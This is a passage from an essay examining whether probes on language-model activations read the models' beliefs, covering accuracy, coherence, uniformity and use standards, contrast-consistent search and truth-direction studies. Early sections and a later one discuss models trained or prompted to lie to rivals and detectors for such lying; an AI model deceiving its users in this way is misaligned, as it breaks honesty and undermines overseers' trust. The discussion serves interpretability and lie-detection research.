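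One plausible explanation is that the ally-only direction lies closer to the answer the model is about to give. The experiment can't confirm this because each push was the same on every trial, and a push towards answering "1" will produce more truthful answers when the secret value is 1 without changing any state that marks truth. Jayabahu also deleted the recovered direction from the activations. The model's behaviour did not change, but a newly trained probe could still read the value perfectly, so the deletion had not removed the information. The model must use the secret value somewhere, because otherwise it could not reliably give rivals the wrong answer.

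### Looking for a false belief

Because the prompt states the value, the AUROC of 0.006 isn't convincing evidence that the model believes the opposite of the truth whenever it talks to a rival. If we didn't know what information the model had, we might well mistake a result like this for a systematically false belief.

Adding correctly labelled examples of the difficult cases, as Jayabahu did, doesn't help with this question. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on his uncle's advice, but they are the reverse of what his uncle believes. Similarly, if a model had false beliefs about a subject and the probe's training data covered that subject with correct labels, the probe would learn to reverse the model's state and output the truth. A probe's probabilities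 may also have an excellent Brier score without being the model's credences, because training penalises the probe, not the model, for bad probabilities.

To catch a false belief, a researcher has to train the probe on settled facts, leaving out the suspect subject, and then apply it to that subject unchanged. Herrmann and Levinstein propose this order. We follow the same order when we apply the principle of charity to a foreign speaker, learning her words from talk of chairs and rain before we judge her wrong about money. But the method assumes that the probe tracks the same property in the suspect subject as in the settled facts, and good performance on one set of trials may not show that it does. The probes with AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 had performed equally well on the trials where Jayabahu first checked them.

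Independent evidence of what the model believes would help, and one source is the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Cooney used this reasoning to check that 13 models trained to lie held beliefs different from the ones they stated. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check had favoured beliefs that show up in writing.

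Another source is the standard that Herrmann and Levinstein set aside. We can sometimes say which falsehood a model ought to believe, because the world changed after its developers collected the training text. In Williams's example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but the model should still believe the capital is Warsaw. A probe that output "true" for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" might only be detecting a common sentence. A better test would be "Poland's capital is further north than London", which is true if the capital is Warsaw and false if it is Kraków, and which few people are likely to have written. If a probe trained on unrelated facts output "true" for this and many similar sentences, a false belief would be a better explanation than popularity, though the accuracy standard would count every output as a mistake.

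## Must a believer's states fit together logically?

If a model still believes Warsaw is Poland's capital after the move to Kraków, its belief is out of date, but its other beliefs should agree with it. It should reject "Warsaw is not the capital of Poland" and accept "The Polish capital is Warsaw". Herrmann and Levinstein's second standard, coherence, requires this kind of agreement. If a probe reads on/off beliefs, they should be logically consistent, or nearly so. If it reads credences, they should satisfy the axioms of probability, so the credences in a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and the credence in "A and B" should never be higher than the credence in A. Rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its value, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

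Herrmann and Levinstein also require what they call richness. If a method can decode a model's attitude to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author", it must also work when "and" joins the two sentences. Without richness there would be little coherence to test, because most of logic concerns how simple sentences relate to compound ones.

A researcher can check coherence without knowing the answers. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the model's credences in the two options should add up to 1. The test also covers the disputed claims that the accuracy standard has to leave out. Coherence also matters for measurement. If the probe's output changed when Paris and Proust swapped places in the sentence, we couldn't say which output was the model's credence.

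### Beliefs that stand alone

Some philosophers think that a state can't be a belief unless it fits with many others. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak tree. He doubts that the dog believes the cat is in the tree, because believing anything about a tree seems to require many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. Without these, he sees no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree. On this view, called holism, a belief has its content only as part of a system. Herrmann and Levinstein also take from Davidson the point that the system must be largely coherent to contain any beliefs.

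Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) reaches a similar conclusion by considering subdoxastic ("below belief") states, which carry information but are cut off from general reasoning. Suppose a linguist's brain uses a rule of grammar to understand sentences, although she could not state the rule. She also believes that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky's theory is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because she can't combine the stored rule with her beliefs about linguistics. If she believed the rule, even on bad evidence, she would probably draw the conclusion. Stich also held that people are usually conscious of their beliefs when they attend to them, but this is hard to check for in a language model.

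Stich's integration condition is stricter than coherence. A model might have learned "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" from different passages and stored them in states that never interact. The two states would then be consistent only because the passages were. To test for integration, a researcher would have to change one state and see whether related states change accordingly, for example by making the model treat Kraków as the capital of Poland and checking whether the latitude it gives for the capital changes to match.

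### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used coherence to find a model's beliefs. They avoided human labels because people make mistakes and a model may come to know things that its raters don't. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-or-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

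Write q(A) for the probe's output on the "Yes" version and q(not A) for its output on the "No" version. Training adjusts a linear probe to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

(q(A) + q(not A) − 1)² + min(q(A), q(not A))²

The first term penalises pairs of outputs that don't add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller output in each pair towards zero, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for everything.

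| q(A) | q(not A) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the method averages q(A) and 1 − q(not A). For the pair in the first row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2, or 0.85, so the answer is yes.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method answered 71.2 per cent correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for any general bias towards one reply, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained on labels reached 83.7. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. They note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the model may have been confused by the unfamiliar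 format rather than giving answers it knew to be wrong.

As the last row of the table shows, a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss as the original, so the method can't distinguish "true" from "false". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels. They also point out that conjunctions could settle the matter in principle. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Reversing all three answers makes "A and B" true even though A is now false, which is impossible. Richness therefore rules out the reversed probe, but not much else.

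### Eight coherent valuations

Take three sentences:

- A: Paris is in France.
- B: Penguins can fly.
- C: The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

The sentences A, B and C are independent, meaning that any combination of truth and falsity is possible, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign them truth values. Each assignment extends to compound sentences by the usual rules. "Not B" is true when B is false, "A and C" is true when both parts are, and "B or C" is true when at least one part is.

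| A | B | C | not B | A and C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | true | true |
| true | true | false | false | false | true |
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | false | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | false | false |

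No row contains a contradiction, and adding compound sentences can't create one, because the rules fix each compound's value from the values of its parts. Each row is also a complete and correct description of some possible world, and the fourth describes ours. Since all eight are coherent, a test of coherence alone gives no reason to prefer the fourth to the others. If we allow credences, any weighted average of the rows is coherent too, so there are infinitely many coherent assignments.

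Adding sentences makes this worse. With 1,000 independent sentences, the number of coherent valuations has 302 digits. Sentences that exclude each other, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", rule out some combinations, but only those that hold in no possible world. Labelling some sentences as true or false helps more. If A is labelled true and B false, two rows remain, one with the truth about the Great Wall and one with the popular myth, and both are correct about A and B.

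A probe can read only what the activations contain in a form it can use, so the practical question is which coherent valuations a model is likely to compute. Of the properties that Herrmann and Levinstein suggest satisfy coherence as well as truth does, only "true at world w" does so exactly. The others, such as "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable", are properties that accuracy also failed to exclude, but they can violate coherence. Suppose Ann believes A and B, Ben believes only A, and Cara believes only B. Most of the three believe A and most believe B, but most don't believe "A and B". And if a true sentence is hard to verify, neither it nor its negation is true and easily verifiable. With enough varied sentences, coherence could rule out both properties, but not the opinions of one consistent person who is wrong.

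### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The loss used by contrast-consistent search is weaker still, since it compares each answer only with its opposite. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize this loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of questions, such as having an odd number of letters. If q(A) is 1 and q(not A) is 0 for every question with the property, and the reverse for every question without it, both terms of the loss are zero. A second theorem extends the result to probes with outputs between 0 and 1.

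They accept that this proves only that such probes are possible, since a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might not find them. So they ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They prompted the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained the probe 50 times from different random starting points. A substantial number of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance.

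In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe could get this result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Their third experiment avoids stating Alice's opinion. The task was to pick a text's topic, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes reproduced her wrong answers on texts about companies, though they did well on the other topics.

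Stricter coherence conditions would exclude "banana", because the presence of a randomly added word won't follow the rules for "and". Farquhar and colleagues agree that better methods could avoid such trivial distractions. Alice's opinions are harder to exclude because they may be entirely consistent. Keeping track of what many people and groups believe would help a model trained on the internet, and each consistent set of opinions behaves like a row of the table. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that adding more consistency conditions won't solve the problem.

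The coherence term may not have produced the original successes. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This method does not test whether the outputs add up to 1, yet it was right 70.1 per cent of the time, against 71.2 for the full method. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods usually gave the same answers. It seems that the successes came mostly from pairing the sentences. They are therefore poor evidence that coherence leads to truth, and for the same reason the method's failures are weak evidence against coherence as a test of a state found in some other way.

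The method also fails on negated sentences, as the supervised probes did. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that it did not generalise to them even when the training data included some. Although the method is built on negation, when the pairs differ only in a final "Yes" or "No", the loss connects only the two versions of one question. It does not require "Does the earth orbit the sun? Yes" to agree with "Does the earth not orbit the sun? No". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that on some datasets training does not reliably produce a probe that performs well.

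### Measuring incoherence

A natural improvement is to check many related claims at once. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure the distance between a set of credences and the nearest set that obeys the axioms of probability. Suppose someone assigns a credence of 0.5 to warm rain tomorrow, 0.3 to cold rain and 0.6 to rain. If all rain is either warm or cold, the first two credences should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.2 too high. Measured by squared differences, the nearest coherent credences spread the correction equally. They are about 0.43, 0.23 and 0.67, and the total squared difference is about 0.013.

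The first term of Burns and colleagues' loss is a special case of distance from coherence. For the pair 0.9 and 0.2, the nearest coherent pair is 0.85 and 0.15, and doubling the total squared difference gives 0.01, as in the table. Hess and Levine suggest training several probes on different layers and phrasings, then measuring the incoherence of all their outputs together. They conjecture that a model's beliefs, if it has any, come from a bundle of internal rules of thumb. If the outputs are nearly coherent, we might say that the model has beliefs about those claims. If they are far from coherent, either it has none or the probes have missed them. This is better than measuring only a sentence and its negation, but all eight rows of the table are at a distance of zero from coherence, so the measure can't distinguish them.

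In 2026, researchers applied a distance of this kind to current probes. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, were interested in how firmly a model's other commitments support a belief. A model might give similar probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. They adapt a condition from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should stay probable given anything that the believer doesn't reject. The graded stability of a belief P is the share of those other claims x for which

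Pr(P | x) > t

where t is a threshold for belief. If a model doesn't reject 200 other claims, and P stays above the threshold given 150 of them, the stability of P is 0.75.

To estimate these quantities, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to classify sentences as true, false or neither, using sentences about invented places as examples of "neither". They counted sentences classified as "true" as believed and those classified as "neither" as cases of suspended judgement, and set t at the lowest probability of "true" among the believed sentences. To estimate Pr(P | x), they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and used another probe to estimate the probability that it was true. They did this for 12 models, with sentences about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

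They then asked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could all come from one consistent distribution. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs met this condition exactly in any combination of model and subject, but the failures were mostly small. For the typical model, the median adjustment needed to reach coherence was 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

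These figures are encouraging, though less so than they look. The probes learned from correctly labelled sentences, including conditionals. Correct labels are always coherent, so a reasonably accurate probe will be roughly coherent whether or not the model has coherent beliefs. Dies and colleagues also don't rescale the stability scores for the chance that x is false, so a model's uncertainty about x can lower its score for "Given x, P" even when x is irrelevant to P.

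A behavioural test gives some independent support. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge the model's answer three times. The model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. Only 11 of these differences were clearly distinguishable from zero, and one clear difference went the other way.

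### People are incoherent too

One objection to the standard is that people fail it. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants judged that a politically active woman named Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. No probability distribution allows this, but nobody concludes that the participants had no beliefs about Linda.

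Herrmann and Levinstein reply that coherence comes in degrees. People are coherent enough that it is useful to talk about their beliefs, and the more coherent a model's states are, the more sense it makes to call them belief-like. This seems right, and measures of distance from coherence make it precise. But it leaves open how much coherence is enough, and a single number may not show how the incoherence is distributed among the states.

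In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalls that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different beliefs guided him on different occasions, and he never put all three together. Philosophers call such beliefs compartmentalised, or fragmented. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs are consistent with each other, so a test that compares claims in pairs, as Dies and colleagues' does, would not detect the inconsistency.

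Compartmentalised beliefs differ from Stich's subdoxastic states because each of Lewis's beliefs was available for reasoning and could guide what he did. When he noticed the conflict, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran from northeast to southwest. A stored rule of grammar doesn't change in this way when a linguist's beliefs conflict with it. A model might similarly have one consistent set of beliefs when it answers exam questions and another when it continues a story. Pooling the two would make the model look incoherent. Putting the conflicting claims in one prompt and checking whether the model revises any of them would be more informative.

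Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, studied the related question of whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its input gets longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a model's skill at finding right answers could not affect the result. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the same models also made more logical errors, so keeping to a belief and reasoning well from it may be separate abilities.

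### Do the rules of coherence apply to language models?

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but standards of rationality don't apply to a toaster. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call things like toasters arational, and argue that language models trained only to predict text are arational too. They start from the claim that a belief is defective if it is false, while imagining something false is not a defect. A man who isn't a head chef makes no mistake by imagining that he is one, but he does if he believes it. Since training on text rewards prediction and not truth, they conclude that a text predictor's states aren't beliefs, even if those states represent the world.

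They also think there is no reason for such states to be consistent. People should have consistent beliefs because the world they are trying to describe contains no contradictions, whereas text from the internet is full of them. But like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they think that tuning can tie a model's states to the truth. Those states should then be consistent, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

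For credences, Hofweber and colleagues first have to say what a model's credence is. They propose asking the model whether p is the case and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If "yes" and "no", each counted with its equivalents, have total probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and evasive replies have the rest, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and "not p" to add up to 1. If they don't, that counts against the model's rationality, not the definition. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the definition doesn't work for a model that lies, because it depends on what the model says.

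One argument that credences should obey the probability axioms rests on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth however things turn out. For example, credences of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A are incoherent because they don't add up to 1. The nearest coherent pair is 0.85 and 0.15. If A is true, the squared errors of the incoherent pair add up to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while those of the coherent pair add up to 0.045. If A is false, the totals are 1.45 and 1.445. The coherent pair has the smaller error either way, so anything that aims at the truth has a reason to prefer it.

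The weakest step is the claim that contradictory text gives a model no reason to be consistent. If half of a town says that the pharmacy shuts at six and the other half denies it, a model needs a consistent account of who says what to predict both groups well. People also learn much of what they know from others who contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that such an account is useful only for prediction, so the model's states still don't aim at truth. But then the distinction between tuned and untuned models depends entirely on that aim, and they concede that human raters may reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true.

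For Davidson, a system with badly incoherent states has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think a model tuned for truthfulness can have beliefs and be irrational, and that inconsistent answers may also mean it has accurately learned contradictory training text. To separate these explanations, some of them trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities were more incoherent when the text was, which Hofweber and colleagues take largely as a sign that rational norms are effective. But a model that had only learned to predict the text would show the same pattern, and they argue that such a model is under no norm of coherence.

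## Must the same code serve every subject matter?

A probe trained on settled facts can reveal a false belief about another subject only if the model marks truth the same way in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein make this their third standard, uniformity. The same decoding scheme has to work for the model's beliefs about where cities are, which of two numbers is larger and whether a person would be good at a job. A scheme that works for numbers but not for cities fails this standard. So does one that the researcher has to reverse from one subject to the next, even if truth always lies along the same line in activation space.

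Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers, x and y. True sentences about cities have activations at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe trained on these learns to call a sentence true when x is positive. The table shows what happens when this probe is applied to three other invented subjects.

| Subject | True sentences | False sentences | Correct verdicts from the cities probe |
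|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (−3, 1), (−3, −1) | 4 of 4 |
| Numbers | (1, 2), (−1, 2) | (1, −2), (−1, −2) | 2 of 4 |
| People | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 0 of 4 |

Suppose a model encodes truth along the same direction, x, for sentences about cities and rivers. For sentences about numbers, it encodes truth along y, at right angles to x, so a probe trained on cities does no better than guessing, although a new probe could separate true sentences from false ones perfectly. For sentences about people, it encodes truth along x in reverse. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between perfect uniformity and none, and they treat uniformity as a matter of degree.

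Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly because we can check accuracy only where we know the answers, and coherence allows too many valuations. If a probe read truth in the same way everywhere, we could apply it to "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and learn what the model believes. They also call uniformity a pragmatic standard. If a model marked truth in a different place for every new sentence, nobody could find the marks, so it would not be useful to say that the model represented truth. How uniform a model looks therefore depends on the decoding methods available. For example, probes work better at later layers on sentences with more "and"s and "or"s. If a theory told researchers which layer to read for which sentence, Herrmann and Levinstein would count the whole procedure as one scheme.

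### Cities and their negations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple true and false sentences and plotted the activations of three LLaMA-2 models along the directions in which they varied most. In the two larger models, true sentences separated clearly from false ones within most datasets, but the direction that separated them sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction for sentences about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same sentences with "not" added. In that model, true and false sentences also separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", whereas in the 70-billion-weight model they separated along a common direction.

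Herrmann and Levinstein take the result about cities as weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark suggest an explanation that allows for a shared direction. An activation might record both whether a sentence is true and how closely its words are associated. When the words are closely associated, an affirmative sentence about cities tends to be true and a negated one false, as with "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China". If the two effects are equally strong, the directions for affirmative and negated sentences are at right angles, even though both contain the same truth component.

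A probe might also be detecting how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and sentence probability correlated at 0.85 for statements about cities but at −0.63 for their negations, because the 70-billion-weight model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the two were negatively correlated. By contrast, in the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. This is good evidence that one code covers at least two unrelated subjects.

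Bürger and colleagues turned this picture into the formula with a general direction G and a direction P that reverses under negation. After they averaged away differences unrelated to truth, two directions accounted for more than 60 per cent of the remaining variation. Adding German sentences and sentences with "and" or "or" produced no significant third direction. When they left out one topic at a time, a classifier based on G was 93.9 per cent accurate on the missing topic. But when they removed G and P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true sentences about cities from false ones, though it failed on other topics. The activations therefore contained information about truth that was specific to cities, as well as general information.

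All of these results came from one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities at any layer from 4 to 10 separated true from false sentences of the same kind almost perfectly, but it almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. At layer 7, P explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and G about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers G explained more than P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition and not a lasting feature of the model. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar sequence in their 13-billion-weight model, where the two directions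 for cities started out opposite, became perpendicular and finally aligned.

A single probe can therefore work on both affirmative and negated sentences if the researcher picks a late enough layer. Early-layer probes had excellent scores on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, so testing on affirmative sentences alone would not have revealed the problem.

### From sentences to tasks

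A sentence and its negation are about the same thing, so transfer between them is a modest test. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and checks this by training probes on affirmative sentences and testing them on negated ones. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to sets of exam and trivia questions. The position of a falsehood can also affect transfer. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

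Poulis and colleagues suspected that difficulty was the obstacle to transfer, so they varied it while keeping the subject the same. Their hardest factual sentences required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on plain sentences about cities worked on negations and conjunctions, but its performance dropped sharply when the counting sentences listed more than two cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on the simple factual sentences but did much worse on equations with two operations.

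The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. The probe for one-operation equations then transferred perfectly to simple facts, and the probe for two-operation equations, which had transferred weakly before, averaged 0.96. So the model's code for truth seems to become more uniform when someone asks it to judge whether a sentence is correct.

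Some of these failures may not count against uniformity. If a model can't work out a three-step sum, it has no belief about the answer for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the model's answers, and they note that the harder sentences were also longer. The counting result is harder to dismiss, because the 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about which sentences were true.

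In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on some sets of questions work on others. They trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Across 11 models, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on that set. For eight of the models, they then tested the probes on science questions, common-sense questions and a set of claims to verify. They also trained probes on several sets together and tested them on one they had left out. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the eight models, with a simplified probe.

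| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA itself | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained on several sets, tested on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Training the probes on several datasets helped for all five instruction-tuned models but hardly helped for the three versions of GPT-2. The GPT-2 models were also the smallest, so Cho and colleagues can't tell whether size or tuning made the difference. The results in the last column are the best evidence here for a shared code, because each probe was tested on a dataset that wasn't used to train it.

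### One direction or a sum of several

A probe that works on every subject in its training data is weaker evidence of a shared code. In the invented example, the truth directions for cities and numbers are at right angles, so the two subjects share no code. But a probe that calls a sentence true when x + y is positive gets every sentence right in both subjects, because it adds the two directions together. The scores are 3 and 1 for the true sentences and −1 and −3 for the false ones. If a third subject had its true sentences at (1, −1) and its false ones at (−1, 1), x + y would be zero for all of them, and the probe could not tell true from false.

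In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two sets that test for lying. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, so they infer that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had missed it. When they removed the general directions, they found others that worked within one kind of statement and were near chance elsewhere. In their view, directions of every degree of generality coexist.

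However, the joint probe was trained on examples from every set, so it could have been a sum of narrower directions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, partly because steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the narrower directions improved it.

The two failures are also weaker evidence about truth than they seem. For one set, the researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a made-up biography of an expert who favoured a different answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a lie, but it might have accepted the expert's view. For the other set, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked only truth would rank that set backwards and score near 0. A score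 near 0.5 suggests that the instruction interfered with whatever the probe was reading. Tuning the 70-billion-weight model as an assistant seems to have contributed to the first failure, since probes for the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the switched answers before tuning and 0.62 afterwards.

The angle between two probes' directions, which researchers often use to summarise such results, can mislead. Suppose one probe computes x + 5y and another computes x − 5y, where x typically varies by about 10 and y by about 0.1. The two directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.92 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite). Yet the probes almost always agree, because the y term is too small to matter. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which raises the cosine in this example to 0.995. Their weighted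 measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between sets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Cho and colleagues report an ordinary cosine of only 0.08 between probes for TruthfulQA and for another question set, HaluEval. A cosine so close to 0 would suggest roughly chance performance, but the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, which is worse than chance.

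A shared direction could arise in training because it helps a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. This fits the earlier point that representing how reliable a speaker is helps with predicting text. A shared direction is useful if people who are wrong about cities are usually wrong about chemistry too, but separate directions would predict better if people tend to be reliable on some subjects and not others. Real text probably contains both patterns, so we should expect roughly a mixture of general and specific directions.

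### A believer with more than one code

The ordinary idea of belief doesn't seem to require the same code for every subject. A creature might store the locations of things in one part of its brain, as a kind of map, and the characters of its companions in another, as a kind of list. If it used the map to find water and the list to choose its company, it would surely have beliefs about both subjects. A scientist who had decoded the map would still be unable to read the list, but that wouldn't show that the creature lacked beliefs about its companions.

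Herrmann and Levinstein concede most of this. They accept that a model with a piecemeal way of tracking truth would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They acknowledge that uniformity departs from popular accounts of belief, some of which don't require inner representations. But they defend it as a standard for researchers who study models from the inside and need a representation they can find and interpret. If these researchers understood the creature well enough to know when to consult the map and when to consult the list, their combined method would meet the standard.

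This reply is reasonable, but it means that failing the test is not evidence that a model lacks beliefs, since the same model could pass a year later simply because researchers had learned where to look.

A better argument for uniformity concerns error. The cities probe gave the wrong verdict on every sentence about people. Either the model uses a reversed code for people or it has false beliefs about them, and the activations for those sentences look the same in both cases. A new probe trained on correct labels would be right in either case, because it could learn to reverse the signal. HaluEval raises the same problem. Cho and colleagues trained new probes on it, which reached 0.99, and concluded that the model did represent correctness there, but along a different direction. They may be right, but the new probes would also have scored well if the model had systematically favoured the wrong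 answers.

The argument allows different codes for different subjects, as long as researchers have some way to choose the code for each one other than checking which gives the right answers. They can do this for the creature if its anatomy shows which store it consults.

Beliefs about different subjects also have to combine in reasoning, as Stich's integration condition requires. To evaluate a sentence that joins two subjects with "and", a model has to combine its codes for them somewhere. Bürger and colleagues built each conjunction from two statements on the same topic, while Marks and Tegmark, and Poulis and colleagues, joined two statements about cities. "Paris is in France and 81 is larger than 54" would be a more demanding test. If a probe trained on neither subject could decode the truth of such sentences at a late layer, it would matter much less whether the model used different codes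 for the two halves.

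## Does the model rely on what the probe finds?

A state could be accurate, coherent and the same for every subject without influencing anything the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard, use, excludes such states by requiring that the model tend to rely on the state, in a role appropriate for belief, when producing its output. They include this standard because beliefs guide action in both everyday psychology and decision theory. They doubt that researchers can recover a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone, but they think any belief found inside the model should affect its behaviour.

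### What a system could use and what it does use

Yetman, whose account covers representations in general, breaks the idea of use into smaller conditions. The state must carry information about some feature of the world. That information must also be exploitable, meaning that the system can make its behaviour depend on the state in a way that fits what the state is about. For example, a person who can navigate by a map of Toronto can exploit its information about the streets, but a person who can only mop up spilled milk with it cannot. Exploiting the information must enable robust behaviour, which still works when circumstances change a little. Finally, the state must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

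A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activations. If the probe is linear, there is some reason to think that later layers could use the information, since they too begin by multiplying activations by fixed weights. But they may not use it, just as a person with a map she can read may still find her way home by habit. To learn whether they do, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

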